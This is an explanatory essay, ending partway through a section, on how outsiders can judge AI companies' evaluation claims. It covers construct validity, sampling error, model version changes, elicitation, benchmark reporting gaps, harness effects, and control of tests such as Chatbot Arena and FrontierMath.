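# Third-party evaluation and auditing of AI: what makes company disclosures trustworthy

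## What an outsider needs before relying on a company's claim

Third-party evaluation and auditing of AI is the examination of AI systems, and of the companies that build them, by people who neither built the system nor have a stake in the result. Its purpose is to provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim for people who cannot check it themselves. Financial auditors provide assurance to shareholders about a company's accounts, and testing laboratories provide it to shoppers about household products. The arrangements for AI are newer and less extensive. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, test their own systems and publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments rely on such public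 information and on products anyone can use.

Demand for stronger assurance grew during 2026. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, for the US broadcaster NPR, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2026), surveys plans from legislators, the executive branch and industry. It gives the usual arguments for outside assessors (fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise) and adds that tests which reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain very hard to build.

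### What has to be true behind one score

Suppose a company writes in a system card, "The model scores 62% on test Y, below our danger threshold of 70%." Test Y consists of 100 multiple-choice questions about fixing failed laboratory experiments, and the company takes any score under 70% as evidence that the model could not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. An insurer, a hospital or a legislator might want to rely on this claim. None of them ran the test, so they would need to know five things that the claim does not establish.

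First, the test has to measure the risk. Researchers say a test has construct validity if it measures the property its makers say it measures. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers were lenient and accepted an argument that the design better captured what users want.

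In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. For safety concepts, the agreement was often weak. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a well-known bias measure, matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report with a new commercial model. A good result on one safety test is therefore often a poor guide to the result on another with the same label. Weak agreement does not prove a test invalid, since two teams may reasonably mean different things by "bias".

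Validity also depends on what the company concludes from the score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces this to three questions: what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The invented line bases a claim about help with a weapon on a multiple-choice test, so somebody has to argue that the two are connected. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example of such an argument. A score under 60%, the level of science undergraduates, "rules out" expert-level troubleshooting, because picking an answer from a list is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score above 60% is only minor evidence of danger and calls for more testing. This inference works only because the test is easier than the real task, so if test Y were harder than the real task, a score of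 62% would not rule out anything.

The company should have fixed the threshold before seeing the score, since otherwise it can always choose one that the model falls below. The score is also imprecise because it comes from only 100 questions. If they are a random sample of the questions the company might have asked, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 9.5 percentage points either way. That gives a range of 52.5% to 71.5%, which includes the danger threshold. Companies reading benchmark papers would often have to calculate this margin themselves, since Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

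An outsider also needs to know whether the model on offer is the one that was tested. A model's name refers to a configuration of trained weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and hardware, and the provider can change any of these without changing the name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) therefore split a safety claim in two: that some configuration had the property when it was tested, and that the system now behind the name is that configuration. OpenAI attaches a label to its responses to identify the configuration, and they analysed 69,600 observations of this label across six model names over two months. No name referred to one configuration consistently enough to support a safety claim, even among the dated versions that customers choose because they expect them not to change. Many such changes are routine maintenance,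 and a new label does not necessarily mean different behaviour, but an outsider cannot tell from the label which kind of change took place.

An outsider also can't easily tell from a service's answers whether they came from the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers an auditor who sees only the text a service returns and suspects that it sends some requests to a cheaper model. If the service swaps the model in only a small share of cases, most answers still come from the advertised one. An honest service may also run the right model with settings the auditor did not expect, and a crude comparison would wrongly flag this as a swap. The paper's method requires a copy of the advertised model, which outsiders do not have for most of the frontier developers' products.

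The tester must also have tried hard enough. A model can score low because it lacks the knowledge, because it refused some of the questions, or because the tester gave it poor instructions and no tools. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". A developer has a strong reason to do it well on an ordinary leaderboard, but on a test for dangerous abilities a low score is more convenient. Refusals are especially misleading because determined users may later find ways around them, and the score would then understate what the model can do for them. McCaslin and colleagues' standard therefore calls for developers to report the exact version they tested, the safeguards that were active and the elicitation techniques. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against this standard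 in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and found that none gave full details of elicitation. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time.

A company's published results must include the unfavourable ones. Suppose that a model's true success rate is 70%, exactly at the threshold, and that the company runs five equally difficult versions of test Y with 100 fresh questions each. The scores will vary by chance, and the lowest of the five will be about 65% on average. A company that published only that score would mislead readers, even though the score is real. Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. One protection is for the developer to state beforehand which result would overturn its conclusion. Reed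 and colleagues found no concrete statement of that kind in any of the three reports.

Last, the result has to be current. The developer may have updated the model since the test, or users may have found a way of prompting the same model that would raise its score on test Y. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to have a validity period and to lapse if its assumptions fail.

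### Disclosure, evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

The words people use for checking an AI company mean different things. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) uses "third-party AI assessment" as an umbrella term for assessment, evaluation, auditing or verification by outsiders. The invented line helps to separate these terms.

The line is a disclosure, which is anything a developer publishes about its own system or practices. The developer is the first party, so a disclosure is a first-party claim. An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. In this case, someone gives the model the 100 questions and counts the right answers. The company, a hired specialist, a university group or a government institute can run the test. A third party, in the strict sense, neither built the system nor has a stake in the result.

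An audit is an examination of claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. An auditor of the invented line might take the company's own safety policy as the criterion. The auditor would ask for the document that fixed the 70% threshold and look at its date, compare the tested version with the released one, search the logs for other runs of test Y, and then report whether the claim holds. Running the test again could be part of the job, but a fresh score would not reveal the missing runs. (The vocabulary is not settled. Brundage and colleagues stretch "evaluation" to cover the analysis of organisations as well as models, and use "verification" for confirming a particular claim.)

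Certification is a statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard. A certification body might confirm that the company has a proper procedure for testing models before release. Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 cover this kind of procedure. The company could deserve the certificate even if its 62% figure were wrong.

Accreditation is an oversight body's formal recognition that an auditor, laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. The accrediting body would normally examine the auditor's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, not the model itself. The European think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to provide a clear accreditation scheme for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that inspects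 the auditors of public companies.

### Why publishing more does not settle the matter

Brundage and colleagues argue that, for frontier systems, publishing everything an outsider would need to check the five conditions cannot be enough.

Companies keep some of the evidence secret for good reasons. A full set of questions and model answers about dangerous laboratory work could help the people the test is meant to guard against. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. Details of how a company protects its model from theft would help someone steal it.

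Much of the rest needs an expert reader. A hospital manager given all 100 questions could not judge whether they resemble the steps at which a novice would fail. However much a company publishes, it still chooses what to show, and it also wants to release the model on time. Brundage and colleagues describe this as companies "checking their own homework". McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial solution to the problem of secrecy, in which the developer leaves hazardous details out of the public document, gives them to an independent party such as a government institute, and prints that party's statement about them. But this already relies on an outsider whom readers have to trust.

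Publication is still useful because detailed reports let many specialists look for mistakes, while a confidential review has only a few. Audits need disclosures too, because a company that makes only trivial claims gives an auditor little to verify. But a developer can meet all of STREAM's reporting requirements while describing a bad test. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends much more outside assessment, and several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, but its reasons for doubting self-reporting hold up regardless. Whether outside assessors do better depends on how the arrangement is designed, and CDT warns that a poorly designed one could do more to protect AI companies than people.

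### Questions to put to any outside check

The same questions apply whether the assessor is a start-up, a government institute or a certification body:

1. Against which criteria did the assessor judge? They might come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own policy, and a company that writes its own criteria can write easy ones.
2. Who chose the test? If the company picked test Y from several candidates, an outsider who runs it faithfully still inherits the choice.
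3. What did the assessor see: the public product, a version without safeguards, the logs, the staff?
4. Who could alter or withhold the report?
5. Who checks the assessor, and what happens to one who does poor work?
6. Is the result comparable with others, and is it still current?

Access, accreditation and comparability cause trouble in almost every attempt to answer them.

An evaluator's access can range from sending prompts to the public product and reading the replies (black-box access) to full view of the weights and training data (white-box access). Only fairly deep access would expose a missing run of test Y. The developer usually decides whether to grant that access, under private contracts that can also give the developer influence over the timing, scope and publication of the findings. Brundage and colleagues have proposed AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale of how much confidence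 an audit can give, partly to make such differences visible. Access is only a beginning, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators working inside companies keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and be open about their methods, their access and the terms of the work.

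Outsiders need someone to vouch for the evaluators, which is the purpose of accreditation. The Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written its own independence standard, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in it. The employment check misses recent jobs at the company under review, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also cannot deal with an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will mean not being invited back. These gaps do not show that any evaluator has softened a finding, but they do show the weakness of letting a profession write its own test of independence when no higher body can enforce or revise the rules.

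Two results are comparable if they were produced in similar enough ways for the difference between them to reflect the systems. The harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and settings used to run a benchmark, can change a score, and so can the answer format. Reed and colleagues give an example from a virology test by the biosecurity group SecureBio. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its models o1 and o3 tied at 59%. SecureBio later ran both on its recommended version, which requires the model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had hidden a real improvement in a skill the test is meant to monitor. When two companies report scores on the same test, a reader cannot tell which model is safer without knowing how each company ran it.

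## A survey of 100,000 published benchmark scores

Published scores seldom come with the details a reader would need to compare them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how often those details are missing from about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The work comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a network of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation. The team used the public record and did not rerun the tests, so the survey cannot show whether the scores are right.

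### Joining the records

The survey draws on three sources. The results come from *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format and public database with software that converts leaderboards, papers and test logs into that format. Descriptions of the benchmarks come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to write a structured summary of each benchmark from its paper and online repository. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as size and release date. The team also had to match model names, because one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4".

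Every score then gets a path with five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. A family is a group of related benchmarks, a composite is a named collection such as an index, a split is a part of one benchmark, and a metric is the scoring rule. For example, the path for a GPT-5 score on "MATH" might run from the MATH family, through the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, to the benchmark MATH-500, its advanced questions and finally accuracy. Without the path, a reader could easily compare this score with one for the algebra questions alone, since people call both "MATH". Each combination of model and path is one entry, and the survey has 50,461 entries.

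For these entries, the software computes four signals:

- Reproducibility: does the entry include the basic settings for running the test again? These are the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's answers, and the maximum length of an answer. Agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task in many steps with tools, also need the harness, the plan and the limits on the run.
- Completeness: how many of 28 fields about the benchmark, such as its goals, scoring and known limitations, have content?
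- Provenance: did the developer, an outsider or both together report the score, and what risks does the benchmark carry?
- Comparability: do scores for the same entry differ by more than a fixed amount between set-ups or between reporters?

### Missing settings

At least one basic setting is missing from 96.5% of the entries. The maximum answer length is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and no agentic entry includes the plan or the limits. Anyone repeating one of these tests would have to guess the missing settings, and if the new score differed, they could not tell whether the original score or their guess was wrong. Even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to repeat, because the check does not cover hardware or the random seed.

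A blank field does not prove that the evaluator withheld the setting, because the conversion software may have missed it in an appendix. Ghosh and colleagues count both cases as gaps. The same caution applies to their comparison of developers with outsiders. On 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark that both groups had reported scores for, the developers' entries contained on average 0.0% of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries only 16.6%. Since the pairs are the same, the difference can't be due to outsiders choosing better-documented tests. But some outsiders may have contributed logs straight from a harness, which include settings automatically, while a developer's score is often just a number in a table. The comparison is therefore good evidence about what a reader can find, but weaker evidence about how candid developers are.

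The median benchmark scores 10.7% for completeness, or three of the 28 fields. This low median mostly reflects how few benchmarks the summarising tool has covered. Only 211 of the 635 have an automatically written summary, which supplies most of the fields. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a summary average 93% and the others 11%. A carefully documented benchmark could therefore score 11% just because it has no summary.

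A test can also be well documented while its published results omit how it was run. The documentation for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, has content in 26 of the 28 fields, but 98% of the test's 5,079 results are reported without a basic setting.

The project's website now covers a larger collection of 134,652 entries, 78% of which leave at least one setting undisclosed, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. This is not necessarily an improvement on 96.5%, because the list of settings has also changed. In *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the Coalition now asks developers for the harness version, the reasoning budget, the test set and the number of attempts, among other things.

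### Few scores have a second reporter

Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% have a score from only one party. Third parties, many of them leaderboards, supply 92% of the entries on the live website. Developers are the only source for 15.1% of the pairs on agentic benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones, but for just 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

The 180 pairs with scores from both a developer and an outsider make up less than 0.4% of the total, so a reader can rarely use this collection to check a company's figure against someone else's. The collection includes only results that somebody contributed or that the software gathered, and it leans towards English-language benchmarks and the largest models. It classifies reports as first-party or third-party based on what the evaluators state about themselves. Outsiders can't score a model on a company's private test, like the invented test Y, unless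 the company shares the questions, so it also matters who controls the questions.

In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organisations scored the same model on the same metric, the scores differed by more than the survey's threshold. These groups are a tiny part of the collection, so the result does not mean that half of all published scores are in dispute. Of the about 900 pairs with more than one reporter, Ghosh and colleagues found a disagreement on any metric in only 7.2%, probably because the reporters of most pairs had no metric in common. On the larger live collection, the figure for disagreement between parties is 21%.

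Some of the gaps are large. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, the AI platform Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models under one name. Ghosh and colleagues have to match names before they can compare scores, and they acknowledge that mistakes in matching benchmarks can create false disagreements.

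### Six points on a hundred questions

The rule for flagging a disagreement is simple. Take the highest and lowest scores, and divide the gap between them by the range of the metric:

(highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

If one organisation reports 62% for a model and another reports 68%, the normalised difference is (68 − 62) / (100 − 0) = 0.06, and the software flags the pair.

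If the test had only 100 questions, though, the gap could easily be due to chance. If each organisation drew its own 100 questions at random from a large pool, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 100), or about 6.7 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 13.2 points, so a 6-point gap is compatible with no real difference. If the model's true success rate were 65% in both cases, two such tests would still differ by six points or more about 40% of the time. Each organisation would need roughly 480 questions for a gap of this size to exceed the margin.

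The rule can also miss real differences. If two organisations each test a model on 10,000 questions and report scores of 62% and 66%, the margin of error on the gap is only 1.3 points. The difference is almost certainly real, but the software does not flag it because it is under five points. Nor does it flag a gap between 94% and 98%, although the lower score means three times as many errors. Ghosh and colleagues concede that their threshold is the same for every metric and takes no account of sampling error. A flag is best treated as a reason to look at how the two organisations ran the test.

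A confidence interval of this kind allows for luck in the choice of questions. If both organisations used the same 100 questions, that luck is the same for both, and the gap must come from their set-ups or from randomness in the model's answers. Repeated runs can separate these two causes. If the model always gets 50 of the questions right and 20 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 30, two single runs with identical settings would differ by six points or more about 15% of the time. If each organisation averaged ten runs, chance would almost never produce such a gap, so they would know to look for a difference in their settings.

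Repeated runs can also show that a benchmark has little to measure. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined three benchmarks that test whether coding agents can make software faster. Each task comes with a reference solution that is supposed to speed up the program. They ran 740 of these solutions three times on each of four types of cloud machine. On SWE-Perf, only 11 of 140 solutions met the benchmark's own standard for a speed-up every time, compared with 39 of 102 on GSO and 411 of 498 on SWE-fficiency. SWE-Perf's timings were steadier than those of the other two, but its median solution cut the running time by just 0.03%, while typical variation between runs was 1.4 percentage points. On the other two benchmarks, the median cut was over 50%.

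### How the harness moves a score

Chance cannot explain the largest gaps. Batzner and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, obtained with different harnesses.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, they treat a score as the product of five stages: collecting the questions, writing the prompt, generating the model's response, extracting and marking the answer, and combining the marks. A choice at any stage can change the score even when the model stays the same. Where they could, they changed one choice at a time. To test choices about marking, they reused the models' stored responses so that nothing else could vary.

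One of the largest effects Berriche and colleagues found came from a line break. The harness for a benchmark called RedSage-Bench stops the model when it starts a new line. Qwen3.6, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning contains line breaks, so the harness cut it off before it answered. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, gave it enough room and removed the reasoning before marking the answer, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. In a test for dangerous skills, a fault like this would make a capable model look harmless.

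Other choices also had large effects, though usually not on every model:

| Choice | Models affected | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to stop the response | 1 of 10 | 85.9 | – |
| Maximum length of the response | 1 of 10 | 81 | – |
| Settings for generating the response | 1 of 10 | 40 | – |
| How to extract the answer | 8 of 10 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Written answers or the probability of each option | 8 of 10 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
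| Style of prompting | 10 of 10 | 40 | 7 |

The medians are much smaller than the maximums. Changing the harness often moves a score by a few points and occasionally lowers one model's score sharply, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which has happened. The harness also affects rankings. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with one common harness, nine of the ten models moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. They don't claim this harness is the correct one, since some of its settings have reasonable alternatives. Their figures apply only to the cybersecurity benchmarks they studied.

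The survey's reproducibility check covers two basic settings, and the rule about line breaks is not one of them. A result could therefore pass the check and still be wrong by more than 80 points.

Even when a report names the harness, that may not be enough to reproduce a score. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation framework, and compared the answers with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. On another, the official responses from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while those from the rerun had content and received some credit.

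For agents, the harness does much more, since it also manages tools, memory and error handling. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) discuss two models that score 62 and 58 on the same agent benchmark. If both ran in the same harness, the scores compare the models within that harness. If each ran in an agent that its developer had tuned for it, the scores compare two complete products and do not show which model is better. Both comparisons are legitimate, but Zhu and colleagues argue that they don't belong in one ranking. Which harness is better can also depend on the model. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific findings, switching from the benchmark's own agent to Claude Code substantially raised accuracy with one version of Claude Opus and lowered it with another.

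### Copied comparisons

A company that releases a model usually prints its scores next to rivals' scores, which it often has not measured itself. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Only eight reran the rival models under one set-up, as the French company Mistral did for its Mistral 7B model. Companies have to copy scores when a rival's model is not available to run, but readers then need to know which scores are copies. In the LLaMA example, a competitor that copied 48.8 instead of 63.7 would gain almost 15 points in the comparison without improving its own model.

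Eight of the 40 reports included an evaluation by a third party. This understates how much outside testing such models get, since a report released with a model cannot include tests that outsiders run later. Still, most readers of a new report have only the developer's evidence. Only four reports mentioned more than one training run, and none of the 26 from 2024 onwards did. A second full training run is very expensive, so Türkoğlu asks only that a report make clear when a result comes from a single run.

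Language models coded the data for this study, and no human has checked their work. A script confirmed that each quotation existed, and the two main coders agreed well on these items (0.73 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The sample came only from models whose documentation links to a paper, so it leaves out the least documented ones.

### Reporting standards and empty fields

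One remedy is to agree on what every report must contain. Every Eval Ever does this for benchmark results in general. A record has a section for each of these:

- the source, including whether the developer or a third party ran the test
- the model, and the service or software that ran it
- the settings, such as temperature and the rule for stopping a response
- the results, with the metric, its range, whether a higher score is better, and any measure of uncertainty
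- optionally, the model's response to each question

A complete record would have let a reader spot the fault with the line breaks. The database keeps conflicting results, so it can hold both LLaMA scores and the reason they differ. However, few fields are required, and contributors may leave out settings they do not know.

STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests by McCaslin and colleagues, calls for much more detail about fewer tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups, some of which are alternatives. A report should explain which threat the test relates to, give a sample question, and state the number of questions and how the answers were marked. It should also give the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, which would help show whether a gap between 62% and 68% could be due to chance. If the developer compares the model with people, it should say who they were and how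 it recruited them. The last group of criteria covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, whether they disagreed, and what they expect of models in the near future.

Public bodies give similar advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators report the configuration they tested and the uncertainty of the result. Government testing institutes have also developed shared guidance.

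Nobody has to fill in a voluntary template, and Every Eval Ever's own records have large gaps. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often each field had content, averaged over the 31 formats from which the results came. The model's name was always there and a link to the source nearly always (96%), but the temperature and the maximum answer length appeared only 23% of the time. When they counted individual results instead, the service or software that ran the model was unknown or missing in 98% of cases. Much of this material is older than the format, so these figures are better evidence of how much information is missing than of how people respond to the format. The same caution applies to two Evaluation Cards fields that were 0.0% full but also new, one for a link to a plan registered before the test and one for whether a benchmark is still maintained.

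Ghosh and colleagues accept that people have rarely adopted forms and checklists of this kind, so they extract as much as they can automatically. Software cannot extract a setting that nobody published, so the project also offers small rewards for submitting results. Organisations that submit through their own account can get a verification mark, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *How to use Evaluation Cards*, and contributors can have their scores appear on the model's Hugging Face page. The only penalty for leaving a field blank is that readers can see it. These incentives may be enough for a university group that wants others to use its benchmark, but they are weak for a company whose score depends on a favourable set-up.

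A leaderboard or a regulator could refuse results with missing settings. Batzner and colleagues chose not to, because a strict rule would have excluded many existing results, and a database without them could not have shown how much information was missing. Stricter rules are easier to apply to new results, particularly where the publisher has something the developer wants, such as a place in a ranking. Ghosh and colleagues warn that even then, developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation when it reflects only good documentation.

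## Who controls the test: Chatbot Arena, FrontierMath and AILuminate

A complete record of how someone ran a test does not reveal who controlled the test itself. Chatbot Arena, now simply called Arena, ranks models by votes from the public. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests. None of the three operators builds frontier models, yet AI companies have had some influence over each test:

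| | Arena | FrontierMath | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions? | Visitors to the site | Mathematicians working for Epoch AI | Writers working for MLCommons |
| Who pays? | Investors and customers, including AI companies | OpenAI | A consortium that includes AI companies |
| Who sees them in advance? | Nobody, but companies collect them as their models answer | OpenAI sees many of them | Anyone can see the practice prompts, but not the official ones |
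| Who can withhold a score? | The company, if the model is unreleased | Epoch AI can publish its own results freely | Developers can keep practice scores private |

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

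Counting wins would be unfair, since some models face weaker opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating and converts the gap between two ratings into the chance of a win:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes, so it can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided they have opponents in common. The method assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample of that model's results.

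### The best of 27 tries

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing breaks this assumption. They analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 unreleased models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google on the main site under code names. A company could see the score of every variant and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on Arena and had complained that the site showed them too rarely. These researchers therefore had an interest in the outcome, but they could also run experiments on the site.

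A small calculation shows why choosing the best score is misleading. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,050. Each measured rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of 11 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 22 points either way. The highest of several such ratings is on average

true rating + c × 11

where c depends on the number of copies. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The best of the 27 will therefore come out at about 1,072, although no copy is better than any other. A rival with a true rating of 1,060 that entered only once would usually rank lower.

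Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. This is correct, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit that noise if it is able to keep the lucky score and discard the other. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Chance would rarely produce a gap of 38 points, so voters probably preferred one version.

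Singh and colleagues' simulations are good evidence that selection raises scores, but they don't reliably show by how much. One part of the paper reports a gain from private testing of about 100 points with ten variants, while another reports about 50 points with 20 variants. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes, which the team chose arbitrarily. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

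Arena also argued that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. The part due to luck does fade, but how fast depends on whether the rating still includes the old votes. If it combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, half of that inflation remains. Arena promised to label such scores "provisional" until a model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, although in the example above ten copies already produce more than three-quarters of the inflation that 27 do.

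New votes don't remove the part of the advantage that comes from picking the variant voters like best. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. It becomes a problem if the public gets a different model. After Llama 4's release, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the leaderboard version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the downloadable version to the site.

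### Training on the voters' questions

Companies also get data from Arena, including visitors' requests, which they can use to train their models. A test is contaminated when a model has trained on its questions or answers, so that its score partly reflects memory. Arena has no fixed list to memorise because visitors keep asking new questions, but people ask similar things from month to month, so training on one month's requests helps a model with the next month's.

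A company with more models on the site collects more of these requests. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, their share of the requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while no model from the start-up Reka took part in more than 3.3%.

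Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for. It also objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out the open-weight ones, and put the correct share at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper gives a similar total of 38.6% when open-weight models are included, and 8.9% for fully open-source models alone.

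The team tested whether Arena data helps by training versions of a model on different mixtures of examples. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. ArenaHard results correlate very closely with Arena's rankings, but that might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that the data helps with Arena-style questions, but it doesn't establish how many points a company would gain on Arena.

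### Arena's rules and income in 2026

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. They asked Arena to publish every score, limit the number of private variants, show models more evenly, remove models from different kinds of provider at equal rates, and list every removal.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts some of this. Arena keeps a public list of retired models. Once it starts testing a publicly released model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score. A company that wants a public score shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test again.

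The policy still allows companies to test several unreleased variants, withdraw any of them and receive the results privately. If a company later releases one of these models, its score is "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes, but the policy does not specify how many. Leaderboard readers therefore cannot see how many variants a company tested before getting its published score.

Arena now earns money from companies that it ranks. In 2025 the company, then called LMArena, began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and promised to rank all released models by the same method regardless of commercial interest. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that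 Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion. None of this shows that a customer has bought a better rank.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath relies on secrecy, which suits a fixed set of problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a leaked answer would save a model a lot of work.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It received the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was preparing as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

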